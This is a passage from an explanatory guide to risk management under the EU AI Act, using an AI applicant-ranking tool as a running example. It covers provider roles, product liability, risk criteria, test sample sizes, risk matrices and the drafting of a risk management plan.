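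A private employer may still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the provider's instructions when it does. If the employer does the assessment poorly, the provider's risk analysis may be the only serious study of how the tool affects applicants. The provider therefore should not omit a question from its analysis on the assumption that customers will examine it.

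### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these circumstances:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

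The boundaries are often unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines several cases close to the running example. The paper is part of a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies may prefer a high threshold for new duties, although the think tank that publishes the paper says they are not responsible for its content.

| What the customer does | Does it become the provider? |
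|---|---|
| Adds staff performance data and video analysis to a hiring tool, and uses it for promotions | Probably |
| Builds a tool that ranks applicants on top of a general assistant | Yes |
| Extends a tool assessed for entry-level jobs to all its vacancies | Unclear |
| Changes the weights of the criteria in the provider's own settings | Unclear |
| Lets recruiters use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |

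For the unclear changes to the hiring tool, much depends on what the provider foresaw in its original conformity assessment, the pre-sale check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the example company lets employers change the weights, it should test the whole range of settings, because an employer could otherwise move one slider and get a ranking that nobody has assessed.

Schnurr argues that a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial. That suggests the employer who uses the tool for redundancies becomes its provider. However, a substantial modification is a change to the system, and this employer may only have uploaded different CVs. Schnurr's example involves new data and new functions, so it does not show whether a change of use alone is enough. Either way, the employer has broken its duty to follow the instructions.

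If the employer becomes the provider, the company stops being the provider of that specific system but remains responsible for the tool at the other 39 employers. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25(2) has listed what the original provider may have to hand over, including technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception hardly helps the example company, because its tool is already high-risk.

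The company should keep the redundancy risk in its plan rather than hope that the employer will manage it. The employer may not know that its role has changed, and it probably has no tests or documentation of its own. The misuse was also foreseeable while the company was still the provider.

### What a contract or usage policy can pass on

A contract can shift only the financial cost of harm. If an employer uses the tool for redundancies despite a ban and the company has to pay damages, an indemnity clause may let the company recover the money from the employer.

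A contract also generally cannot transfer the provider's duties under the Act. Article 25(1) mentions a different allocation by contract only for rebranding. If a recruitment agency sells the tool under its own name, the two firms can agree that the company keeps the provider's duties. The Act has no similar wording that would let the company sell the tool under its own name and make the employers responsible for the tool's risk management.

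A usage policy can reduce risk if it changes what customers do. A ban in clause 14 of the contract probably changes very little, since recruiters rarely read the contract. A warning that appears when someone uploads 800 staff CVs is more likely to work, especially if the tool then refuses to rank them. The contract can support the warning by allowing the developer to check usage records and suspend an employer that ignores it.

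In its plan, the company should therefore credit a policy only with the effect it can observe. Suppose 12 of the 40 employers reject most applications unopened, and nine of them still do so three months after a warning. The warning may have changed the behaviour of three employers, whereas a count of signatures on the new policy would have shown complete success.

### Product liability after 9 December 2026

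The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, further limits what a contract can achieve. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets injured people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although courts may presume some of this in certain cases. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

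The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to certain property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Under its recitals, neither discrimination nor purely economic loss is enough by itself for a claim. An applicant who misses an interview because of a biased ranking would therefore usually have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection. The directive matters far more to the maker of an AI system that recommends insulin doses, because a wrong dose can injure or kill a patient.

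To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a mistake caused by a lapse of concentration. If tired nurses predictably accept a system's insulin dose without checking it, a warning in the manual may not be enough to make the system legally safe.

Manufacturers also remain liable for some defects that arise after the sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes this defence if the defect was caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control can become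 liable as a manufacturer.

A contract cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If a defective dose recommendation and a hospital's careless use together injure a patient, the hospital's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the hospital, and their contract may affect how much it gets.

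## Estimating risks, reducing them and deciding what is acceptable

A list of risks does not tell a developer which ones to tackle first or when it has done enough. To decide that, the example company has to work through six steps:

1. Set criteria for what it will accept.
2. Estimate how probable and how severe each harm is.
3. Test the tool against thresholds chosen beforehand.
4. Apply measures, in the order that Article 9(5) lays down.
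5. Judge the residual risk from each hazard.
6. Judge the overall residual risk of the tool.

The company may have to repeat the steps, because a measure against one risk can increase another. If the tool still fails the criteria after every available measure, the company cannot release it.

### Setting the criteria

Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not set a level of acceptable risk. The draft standard, *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to establish objective criteria but sets no level either. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a provider cannot justify a risk just by being willing to take it. The draft also recommends consultation on the criteria. For a hiring tool, that means consulting applicants as well as employers, because employers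 bear little of the harm.

The criteria for the ranking tool might be:

- The tool never lowers a score because of age, disability or another trait that discrimination law protects, however few applicants this affects.
- The tool wrongly rejects no more than 12% of the qualified applicants in any group.
- The gap between a group's rate of wrongful rejection and everyone else's is below three percentage points, even at the upper end of the test's margin of error.
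- Overall, the tool wrongly rejects no more qualified applicants than recruiters do without it.

These criteria are objective in the sense that the company can check them against evidence, but the numbers may still be wrong. The last criterion at least has an outside reference point, the error rate of recruiters working alone. If a trial shows that they wrongly reject 6% of qualified applicants, the limit for 40,000 qualified applicants a year is 2,400 wrongful rejections. Recruiters are a poor reference point for the gap between groups, because they may discriminate too.

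The three-point limit is a judgement, and the company has to write down its reasons for choosing it. No tool could pass with a limit of zero, since no test can show that a gap is exactly zero.

### One risk in numbers

For simplicity, suppose that the tool labels each application as meeting or not meeting the job's requirements, and that employers reject applications with the negative label without reading them. Employers then wrongly reject every qualified applicant the tool mislabels.

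Of the 200,000 applicants a year, 40,000 are qualified, and 10,000 of these are over 50. Among the qualified applicants, the tool wrongly rejects 14% of those over 50 and 10% of the rest.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Wrongful rejections now | With a gap of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 10,000 | 1,400 (14%) | 1,100 (11%) |
| Others | 30,000 | 3,000 (10%) | 3,000 (10%) |
| Extra rejections of people over 50 | | 400 | 100 |

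If the tool wrongly rejected people over 50 at the same 10% rate as everyone else, it would wrongly reject 1,000 of them a year. Because their rate is higher, it wrongly rejects 400 more. Narrowing the gap to one percentage point would reduce those 400 to 100.

The criteria limit the wrongful rejection rate for each group and the total number of wrongful rejections, as well as the gap, because the company could narrow the gap without helping any older applicant. It could also reduce the gap to one point by making the tool worse for younger applicants, raising their rate from 10% to 13%. The tool would then wrongly reject 5,300 people a year instead of 4,400.

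### Estimating probability

The draft standard defines probability to include people's exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the example, a wrong label does harm only if a recruiter relies on it. If a test showed that recruiters notice and correct 15% of wrong labels, the 400 extra rejections would fall to 340. Without such a test, the company should assume that recruiters correct none.

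*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the estimate also depends on what counts as the event. The chance that a single use of a system causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that at least one use causes harm during the year is high. The 400 extra rejections are 0.2% of all applications and 4% of qualified applicants over 50, and at least one is virtually certain to occur this year. All three estimates are correct, but someone who wanted a low rating would choose the first. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability under several interpretations of the event.

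Rare harms raise a different problem because they may not appear in testing. Suppose the company runs 500 test CVs through the tool and never sees it mix up two applicants' files. A strict frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, would estimate the risk of a mix-up as zero. A Bayesian would start from a prior estimate and adjust it using the test results, so the estimate would stay above zero.

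A simple alternative is to use the upper end of the margin of error. After 500 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (95% confidence), or 1,200 mix-ups in 200,000 applications. The company would need a larger test, or a good argument based on how the software handles files, before it could call this risk negligible.

Gasiola and colleagues warn that estimating a risk as zero when no harm has been observed would reward providers for collecting little data. They call it "risk hacking" when a provider chooses whichever interpretation suits it. Using the upper end of the margin of error removes the reward for collecting little data, because a smaller test then produces a higher estimate.

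### Estimating severity

Severity is harder to quantify. An applicant who loses a fair chance may never know it, and two people may feel the same rejection very differently. Money does not work well as a common unit either. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission's own impact assessment for the AI Act found that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on such harm. An EU court once ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But such an award compensates one person after the event and does not show how much risk a company may impose on thousands of people.

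Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms in order of severity instead. The draft standard allows this, since its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. A scale for the ranking tool might have four levels:

| Level | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|
| 1. Slight | Moves a few places down the list, but the recruiter still reads the application |
| 2. Moderate | Loses one chance at an interview through a random error |
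| 3. Serious | Loses the chance because of age, illness or another protected trait |
| 4. Very serious | Loses chances at many employers for the same reason, or employers learn private health details |

The scale's wording matters more than its numbers. If two people rate a risk separately and disagree about whether it fits "loses the chance because of age", they are disagreeing about facts. If the scale had only "medium" and "high", they might disagree without knowing why.

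### How large a test has to be

Testing under Article 9(6) is meant to identify the most appropriate measures and ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements, but a test that is too small cannot do either.

The company wants to know whether the tool wrongly rejects 14% of one group and 10% of another. It decides to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (the significance level, here two-sided, so that it covers a gap in either direction). It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the power). A standard formula gives the number of people it needs in each group:

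n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.12 × 0.88) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86)]² ÷ (0.14 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,035

The figures 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the chosen significance level and power, and 0.12 is the average of the two rates. The company therefore needs about 1,035 qualified people over 50 and 1,035 other qualified people. Only one applicant in 20 is both qualified and over 50, so a random sample would need about 20,700 applications. This is another reason to add CVs from qualified people over 50 deliberately.

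With 200 people per group, the test would detect the gap only about 23% of the time. A company that ran it and reported "no significant difference" would probably have missed 400 wrongful rejections a year.

Small gaps take far larger tests to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 11% from one of 10% takes about 14,750 people per group, more than all the qualified applicants over 50 in a year. Testers can reduce the number needed by using pairs of CVs that differ only in details revealing age, because each CV then serves as its own comparison. If the older version does worse in 2% of pairs and the younger version does worse in 1%, about 2,350 pairs are enough. But this method would miss a fault linked to anything the testers did not vary, such as the greater length of older people's CVs.

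The third criterion keeps a company from passing just because its test was small. Suppose the company fixes the age fault, then tests 2,500 people per group and finds wrongful rejection rates of 11% and 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is −0.7 to 2.7 points, so the tool passes. With the same rates but only 1,000 people per group, the upper end would be 3.7 points and the tool would fail.

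### Choosing thresholds before the test

Setting thresholds in advance, as Article 9(8) requires, matters because someone who chooses them after seeing the results can make almost any tool pass. Choosing the metric gives as much freedom. In the original example, qualified applicants over 50 are 96% as likely as others to get through (86% against 90%), which sounds reassuring. The same results also mean that they are 40% more likely to be wrongly rejected (14% against 10%).

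Running many comparisons also makes false alarms more likely. If the company makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one even if the tool treats every group alike. The company could therefore dismiss a genuine warning as chance. To prevent this, it should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, for example by repeating that comparison with new CVs and treating a second alarm as real.

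The plan should fix the metric, the threshold, the groups, the sample size and how testers decide who is qualified. If the company later finds a good reason to change one of these, it can record the reason and run a new test, but it should not apply a new threshold to the old results.

### Design first, then controls, then information

If the tool fails, the company has to reduce the risk. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, puts design first, then protective measures, then information and training.

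For the age gap, the three stages might look like this:

1. *Design.* Engineers find that the model treats an old graduation date as a sign of outdated skills. They remove graduation dates before scoring and have the model check each job requirement separately. The gap falls from four points to one, and the tool now wrongly rejects 4,100 people a year in total.
2. *Protective measures.* The tool stops labelling applications close to the cut-off and asks the recruiter to read them. Suppose this halves the wrongful rejections in both groups, after allowing for recruiters' own mistakes. The tool and the recruiters now wrongly reject 550 people over 50 and 1,500 others. That is 2,050 in total, and 50 of them are due to the gap.
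3. *Information and training.* The instructions give the error rates and explain why a negative label is not enough to reject someone. The company counts no further reduction until it has measured one.

The order makes sense because the stages rely on recruiters to different degrees. Removing graduation dates protects applicants at all 40 employers even if nobody reads the instructions. The protective measure works only if recruiters read the unlabelled applications properly, and the instructions work only if recruiters remember them when they are busy.

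In Article 9(5), "where appropriate" applies to protective measures and training, but not to design. The company therefore cannot leave the graduation dates in and just warn employers about the age gap, even if that would be cheaper.

A measure can have side effects. A few jobs require a recent qualification, and without dates the tool may let through people who lack one. The unlabelled applications also give recruiters more to read, so they may skim the rest. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how measures under the Act's different requirements interact, so after a change they should also rerun the tests the tool passed before.

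### What a risk matrix hides

Many companies rate risks with a matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. They score each from, say, 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. With the four levels of severity above, three risks might score as follows:

| Risk | Probability (1–5) | Severity (1–4) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly rejects more applicants over 50 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
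| The tool puts two nearly equal candidates in the wrong order | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A security breach exposes the health details in applicants' CVs | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The products depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, even though they look like measurements. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. If the company numbered the same four levels 1, 3, 10 and 100, their order would stay the same, but the breach would score 100 and the age gap 30. The breach would then become the company's first priority, even though the tool had not changed.

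The matrix is also too coarse to show progress. If a probability score of 3 covers everything from 1% to 10%, the age gap scores 9 both before the design change, at 4%, and after it, at 1%, even though the change spares 300 people a year a wrongful rejection.

Rare, severe harms are easy to overlook in a risk score. The breach and the wrong order both score 4, although the breach could expose thousands of people's illnesses and the wrong order moves someone down one place. Gasiola and colleagues identify the same weakness in expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results. An extreme harm can count as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough.

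Gasiola and colleagues propose a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor rates severity first and estimates probability only for harms above a severity threshold. In their view, the Act follows this logic, since it bans some practices and lists others as high-risk mainly because of how badly they could affect people. For the ranking tool, this approach would put the breach among the risks that need a detailed analysis, regardless of the product of its severity and probability. The company would still have to assess frequent slight harms separately, because they can add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only a little.

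A risk matrix is useful for sorting a long list of risks at a first meeting. It becomes misleading when the company uses the product of likelihood and severity to decide which risks are acceptable.

### From single risks to the total

Article 9(5) requires the risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The overall risk needs its own check because small risks can add up to a large one. After the measures, the tool wrongly rejects 2,050 people a year, below the limit of 2,400. But suppose the company knows of six faults that its test did not cover, such as errors with scanned CVs or unusual employer settings. Each causes 80 wrongful rejections a year and looks minor. If they affect different people, they add 480, and the total of 2,530 exceeds the limit. The company has to fix at least two of the faults before release.

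Errors with a shared cause can do more harm than the same number of independent errors. Suppose a qualified applicant over 50 applied to five employers that used the original tool, with its 14% rate of wrongful rejection. If the errors were independent, the chance of five wrongful rejections would be 0.14 to the power of five, or about one in 18,600. But if the tool misreads something in the CV, it will probably misread it every time, and the chance could be close to 14%. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared cause they fall on the same people, who may be out of work for months as a result.

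Safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, but if both use the same language model, the second may miss almost everything the first missed. When the company judges its total risk, it should therefore ask which single failure, such as a faulty model version, would trigger several risks or disable several safeguards at once.

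### How much reduction is enough

There is no agreement on when a provider may stop reducing a risk. Suppose the company could have a second model, from another supplier, check every negative label. This would cost €200,000 a year and prevent 50 more wrongful rejections, or €4,000 for each. Suppose also that the company, after consulting applicants, values a lost chance at €2,000. Four standards lead to different answers:

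| Standard | Question | Must the company add the second model? |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | Can the company do it? | Yes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Is the cost grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk? | Probably, since the cost is only twice the benefit |
| Cost–benefit | Does the cost exceed the harm prevented? | No |
| Risk–benefit | Do the tool's benefits outweigh the remaining risk? | Only if they do not |

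The Commission's 2021 proposal used the first standard. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this standard was unworkable, because a provider can always add one more measure. The paper drew on the history of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable". The revised version left no room for economic considerations. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to move their economic analysis to a separate document, so the stricter rule made manufacturers' real reasoning harder to see.

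Parliament wanted the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported. The final text drops that "reasonably" and also "as far as possible". It requires design measures "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost, but Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce. Each side can find some support in the wording.

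Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads the final Act as adopting the second standard. On this view, a provider must keep reducing risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate, and must be able to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also becomes stricter over time. A bias that nobody can remove today may be acceptable until a reliable method for removing it exists. Teichmann takes "as far as possible" to mean the same thing as this standard. The dispute over medical devices counts against that, since the Commission rejected the same equivalence there.

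A pure cost–benefit test is hard to reconcile with the words "technically feasible". Its supporters point to the Act's aim of supporting innovation. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the goal of the Act's risk-based approach as an optimal or proportionate balance between innovation and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. But a general aim does not settle how to apply a specific duty.

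The risk–benefit reading goes back to legal analysis of the draft Article 9, including a detailed interpretation from 2023. On that interpretation, a risk is generally acceptable if the system's benefits clearly outweigh it, but the Act's protective purpose limits how much risk a provider may accept, regardless of the provider's own risk appetite. According to the same interpretation, the draft gave no guidance on how to weigh risks against benefits, and ethics had no settled answer to how much fairness is enough.

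The text gives this reading less support than medical device law would. The rules for devices refer explicitly to a benefit–risk ratio. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observed that the proposed Article 9 borrowed much of the language of those rules but left the ratio out, and the final article does not mention it either. Medical devices also differ in practice, because a patient who accepts the risks of a pacemaker also gets its benefits. The ranking tool mainly saves employers time, while applicants bear most of the harm, so a large benefit to employers is a weak reason for applicants to accept a risk.

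The second standard is a sensible choice for the example company. It satisfies every reading except the strictest, and it requires the company to write down the cost of each measure it rejects, so a reviewer can challenge the €2,000 figure.

### Whether rights can be traded like injuries

Some critics object to all four standards when the harm is a violation of rights. Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the risks in the draft Act were threats of rights violations, which are hard to quantify, unlike the threats of physical harm in environmental or health regulation.

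A deeper objection is that rights protect individuals against this kind of calculation. Gasiola and colleagues cite scholars who see fundamental rights as moral limits on what public and private bodies may do. A woman whom the tool rejects because of her age is still wronged, even if the latest update spared 300 other people.

Other critics question who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts the AI Act with EU data protection law. Under data protection law, an organisation must consult the supervisory authority before processing personal data if the risk remains high after it has taken measures. Article 9 doesn't require this consultation, so the example company judges the residual risk of its own product. The post describes the Act as closer to product certification than to a constitutional charter. *The European Union's AI Act* similarly warns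 that the Act may protect fundamental rights far less than it promises.

Technical standards do not remove this concern. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* (2025), Yeung and Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards in their commercial interest. For politically contested products, they want the Commission to preside over the process through "common specifications", its own alternative to harmonised standards. Because prEN 18228 sets no acceptable level of risk, a company can choose a lenient level itself without having to influence the standard.

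Defenders of quantification reply that courts already weigh rights against each other. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice assesses how serious an interference is when it decides whether a limit on a right is proportionate. In their view, this makes quantification compatible with rights, as long as severity comes first. If a system interferes with the core of a right, the harm outweighs any purpose the system serves.

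The draft standard answers the critics in a similar way, by distinguishing absolute rights from qualified ones. It defines an absolute right as one that nobody may limit or infringe, even in a state of emergency. The prohibition of torture is the usual example. A company could not use any failure rate as an acceptance criterion for such a right. The law permits interference with a qualified right under certain conditions. The protection of personal data is a qualified right. The ranking tool has to process applicants' data to work, and the law allows this if the company meets the conditions.

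The draft also defines "privately enforceable" rights, which companies and private individuals have an enhanced legal responsibility to protect under, for example, data protection rules and laws against discrimination. Many fundamental rights bind only states, so without this definition a private company could argue that those rights do not concern it.

This answers only part of the objection. The law allows people to limit a qualified right on conditions it sets, but that does not give a company a quota of permitted violations. A criterion that allowed "up to 100 cases of unlawful discrimination a year" would be as indefensible as one that allowed a single case.

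But refusing to count wrongful rejections would not help applicants either. The original tool wrongly rejected 400 extra applicants over the age of 50 each year, and none of them could have seen the pattern from a single rejection. The company can use numbers to find violations and decide which to fix first without using them to justify leaving some in place, which is why the first criterion for the ranking tool has no threshold.

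### Why a passed test does not settle discrimination

Punzi and colleagues stress that the AI Act applies alongside employment and anti-discrimination law, and they describe compliance with the Act's technical requirements as only a first level of conformity. Even if the ranking tool now meets all its numerical criteria, it could still discriminate unlawfully.

Whether different treatment is lawful depends on the reason for it, which a gap between groups does not show. EU equality law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and is lawful only in limited circumstances. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

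Suppose a one-point gap remains because the model lowers the score of anyone who mentions being over 50. That is probably direct discrimination, however small the gap. If the gap remains because some jobs require a recent safety certificate that fewer older applicants hold, it could be lawful even at five points, provided the jobs really need the certificate. If they don't, a much smaller gap could be unlawful.

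A biased view of who is qualified can also hide discrimination, as with the contractor who underrates foreign degrees. If the company's testers treat an unbroken career as a qualification, the tool can reject everyone whose career was interrupted by illness, and the tests can still show no difference in how it treats qualified applicants.

An average over 40 employers can hide a serious problem at one of them. With a gap of one point, the tool wrongly rejects 100 extra people over 50 across all 40. An average employer receives applications from 250 qualified people over 50 a year, so if one employer's settings caused all 100 rejections, that would be 40% of them. An applicant who sued that employer could cite its figures, and good results at the other 39 would be little defence.

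The company should therefore give its employment lawyer the test result and explain which criteria produce the remaining gap, why each job requires them, how the testers decided who was qualified, and how the results differ between employers. If nobody can explain the gap, the company should keep looking for the cause, even though the tool passed the test.

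## Writing the plan for a high-risk system

The plan for a high-risk system must state what it covers, who is responsible, which risks are acceptable, how the company will find, test and reduce risks, and what it will do after release. These contents come from standards, several articles of the AI Act, and the Act's Annex IV, which sets the minimum content of the technical documentation that a provider prepares before sale to show compliance.

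In the table, "required" means the Act obliges the company to do the item and document it, though not necessarily in a document called a plan. "Good practice" means the item comes only from standards.

| Item | Source and status | What the plan must say | Extract for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and life cycle | Required: Article 9(2), Annex IV(1) | Product, version, intended purpose and phases covered | "Version 3.2, including the licensed model, from design until the last employer stops using it." |
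| Responsibilities | Required: Article 17(1)(m). Good practice: an owner for each risk | Who does each task and who can stop a release | "The risk lead judges the test results and can stop a release. The head of product cannot overrule this." |
| Acceptability criteria | Required: a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable, Article 9(5). Good practice: written criteria set beforehand | A limit for each kind of harm and the reason for it | "The tool wrongly rejects no more than 12% of the qualified applicants in any group." |
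| Methods | Required: a detailed description of the process, Annex IV(5). The company chooses the methods | How the company will identify and estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse | "FMEA for the whole tool, STPA where it influences a recruiter, and interviews with twelve applicants." |
| Tests and thresholds | Required: Article 9(6) and 9(8), Annex IV(2)(g) | Metric, threshold, groups and sample size | "2,500 qualified applicants over 50 and 2,500 others. The upper end of the 95% interval for the gap must be below three points." |
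| Checks that measures work | Good practice, partly covered by the tests under Article 9(6) | How the company will confirm that each measure is in place and reduces harm | "After each fix, a second engineer inspects the released version and repeats the test that found the fault." |
| Minors and vulnerable groups | Required: Article 9(9) | Which groups the system could harm and how the tests cover them | "The tool leaves applications from people under 18 unscored. Tests include disabled people and people out of work for over a year." |
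| Overall residual risk | Required: Article 9(5). Good practice: a fixed method | How the company will add up the remaining risks, and the limit | "Before each release, the risk lead adds up all known wrongful rejections. The limit is 2,400 a year." |
| Review dates | Required: regular review, Article 9(2). Good practice: fixed dates | When the next review is due and what would bring it forward | "Every 1 March, and whenever the supplier changes its model." |
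| Data after release | Required: Articles 9(2)(c) and 72, Annex IV(9) | What the company will collect, from whom and how often | "Each month the risk lead receives all complaints about rankings and the usage records of all 40 employers." |
| Records | Required: Articles 9(1), 11 and 18 | What the company keeps, where and for how long | "Every version of this plan, the list of risks and the signed test reports, for ten years after the release." |

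The acceptability criteria also need a rule for risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For example, last year's count of CVs with hidden instructions is a poor guide to next year's, because applicants adapt. The company could disregard probability and accept such a risk only if the worst plausible outcome is slight or a design measure blocks every known version of the attack.

Checking a measure takes two steps because it may not be fully in place, or it may be in place and not work. Engineers may have removed graduation dates from CVs but not from the cover letters that the tool also reads. Inspecting the released version would reveal this. If the dates are gone everywhere but the age gap remains, only repeating the original test would show that the measure has failed.

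The draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) counts decommissioning as part of a system's life cycle. When an employer cancels its contract, the tool's scores may stay in the employer's recruitment software, and a recruiter may use them two years later to search for past applicants. The plan can require the company to delete the scores it controls and ask the employer to delete the rest.

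A company whose tool is intended for adults still has to estimate the risk to minors, because using the tool to rank 16-year-old apprentices is foreseeable misuse. The company therefore can't write "not applicable" beside minors, even though Article 9(9) refers to the system's intended purpose.

### Where the list comes from

Clause 4.5 of the draft standard covers the risk management plan, and clause 4.6 covers the risk management file. The free preview ends before the text of either clause, and the full draft, *AI Risk Management*, costs from €173.40 in its German edition. The best public guide to the likely content of both clauses is the medical device standard ISO 14971, because the draft takes its definition of the risk management file from that standard and arranges most of its clauses in the same order.

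The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 requires a plan to contain seven things:

1. the scope of the work, including the device and the phases of its life cycle;
2. responsibilities and authority;
3. requirements for reviewing the work;
4. criteria for acceptable risk, including for risks whose probability the manufacturer cannot estimate;
5. a method for evaluating the overall residual risk, and criteria for accepting it;
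6. activities to verify that measures are in place and effective;
7. activities to collect and review information from production and use.

The table's other four items (methods, tests, vulnerable groups and records) come from the AI Act. The draft standard also goes beyond ISO 14971, with separate clauses on acceptability criteria and testing, and an annex on fundamental rights. It defines a test plan as a document in the risk management file, so the main plan can refer to it instead of repeating every detail.

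### The status of the draft, and what to use meanwhile

According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the risk management draft was ready in December 2025 and went to the Commission before the public enquiry. The enquiry began on 7 May 2026. A catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* lists a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027.

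In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the key AI standards available by the end of 2026. To save time, they decided that if a draft passed the enquiry, they could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The first edition could therefore contain faults that commenters have already pointed out, and a company that follows it may soon have to revise its plan.

The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has also criticised the process. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

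After publication, the risk management standard must still be cited in the Official Journal, which took about three months for the quality management standard, EN 18286. At the same pace, the citation would come around the end of June 2027, five months before Article 9 begins to apply to hiring tools. A company that waited until then would have little time to test its product and fix any problems.

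Until then, the company can use the Act as its checklist and base the plan's structure on ISO 14971 and the draft. Point 7 of the European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to describe in detail how it meets the requirements and to list the other standards it has used. The example company would list ISO 14971 and the dated draft, and explain any departures from them.

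Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a free *Risk management guideline* for use until harmonised standards are available. It cites the draft standard and ISO/IEC 23894 as the basis for risk management. AESIA describes its guides as non-binding, so following them gives no presumption of compliance. The guideline's text also predates the 2026 amendment, so developers have to check its dates and its advice for small firms against the current Act.

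### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 can contribute

Many developers already use an international AI standard, either ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an organisation-wide AI management system, or ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management. Both standards define risk differently from the Act and focus on organisations. The European Commission also found in its 2024 analysis that they concentrate on guidance, contain few requirements and leave technical gaps. It wants harmonised standards to be product-oriented, prescriptive and tailored to the risks in the Act.

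The criticism about guidance applies mainly to ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that companies can be certified as meeting, but these concern how the organisation manages AI. A company could be certified even if its tool wrongly rejected far more older applicants than younger ones, because the standard sets no limit on that gap.

ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, which lets an organisation share a risk through insurance or take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, but neither option would satisfy Article 9(5).

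Much of the work is still reusable. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) summarises the process in 23894, which includes consultation, defining scope and criteria, identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and choosing how to treat them. The example company could keep its interview notes, its descriptions of how employers use the tool and its list of possible causes. It would have to replace any criteria based on harm to the business and re-rate each risk by the harm to applicants.

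A company can reuse the training records, document control and internal audits it set up for ISO/IEC 42001. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, sees significant overlap between that standard and the new quality management standard in these areas. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society. That assessment is a good starting point for the harm column, although it may not be backed by estimates or tests.

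### From the plan to the file

ISO 14971 requires the risk management file to let a reader trace each hazard through the analysis, the evaluation, the control measures, the checks on those measures and the remaining risk. The file can consist of references to documents kept elsewhere, as long as staff can retrieve them promptly.

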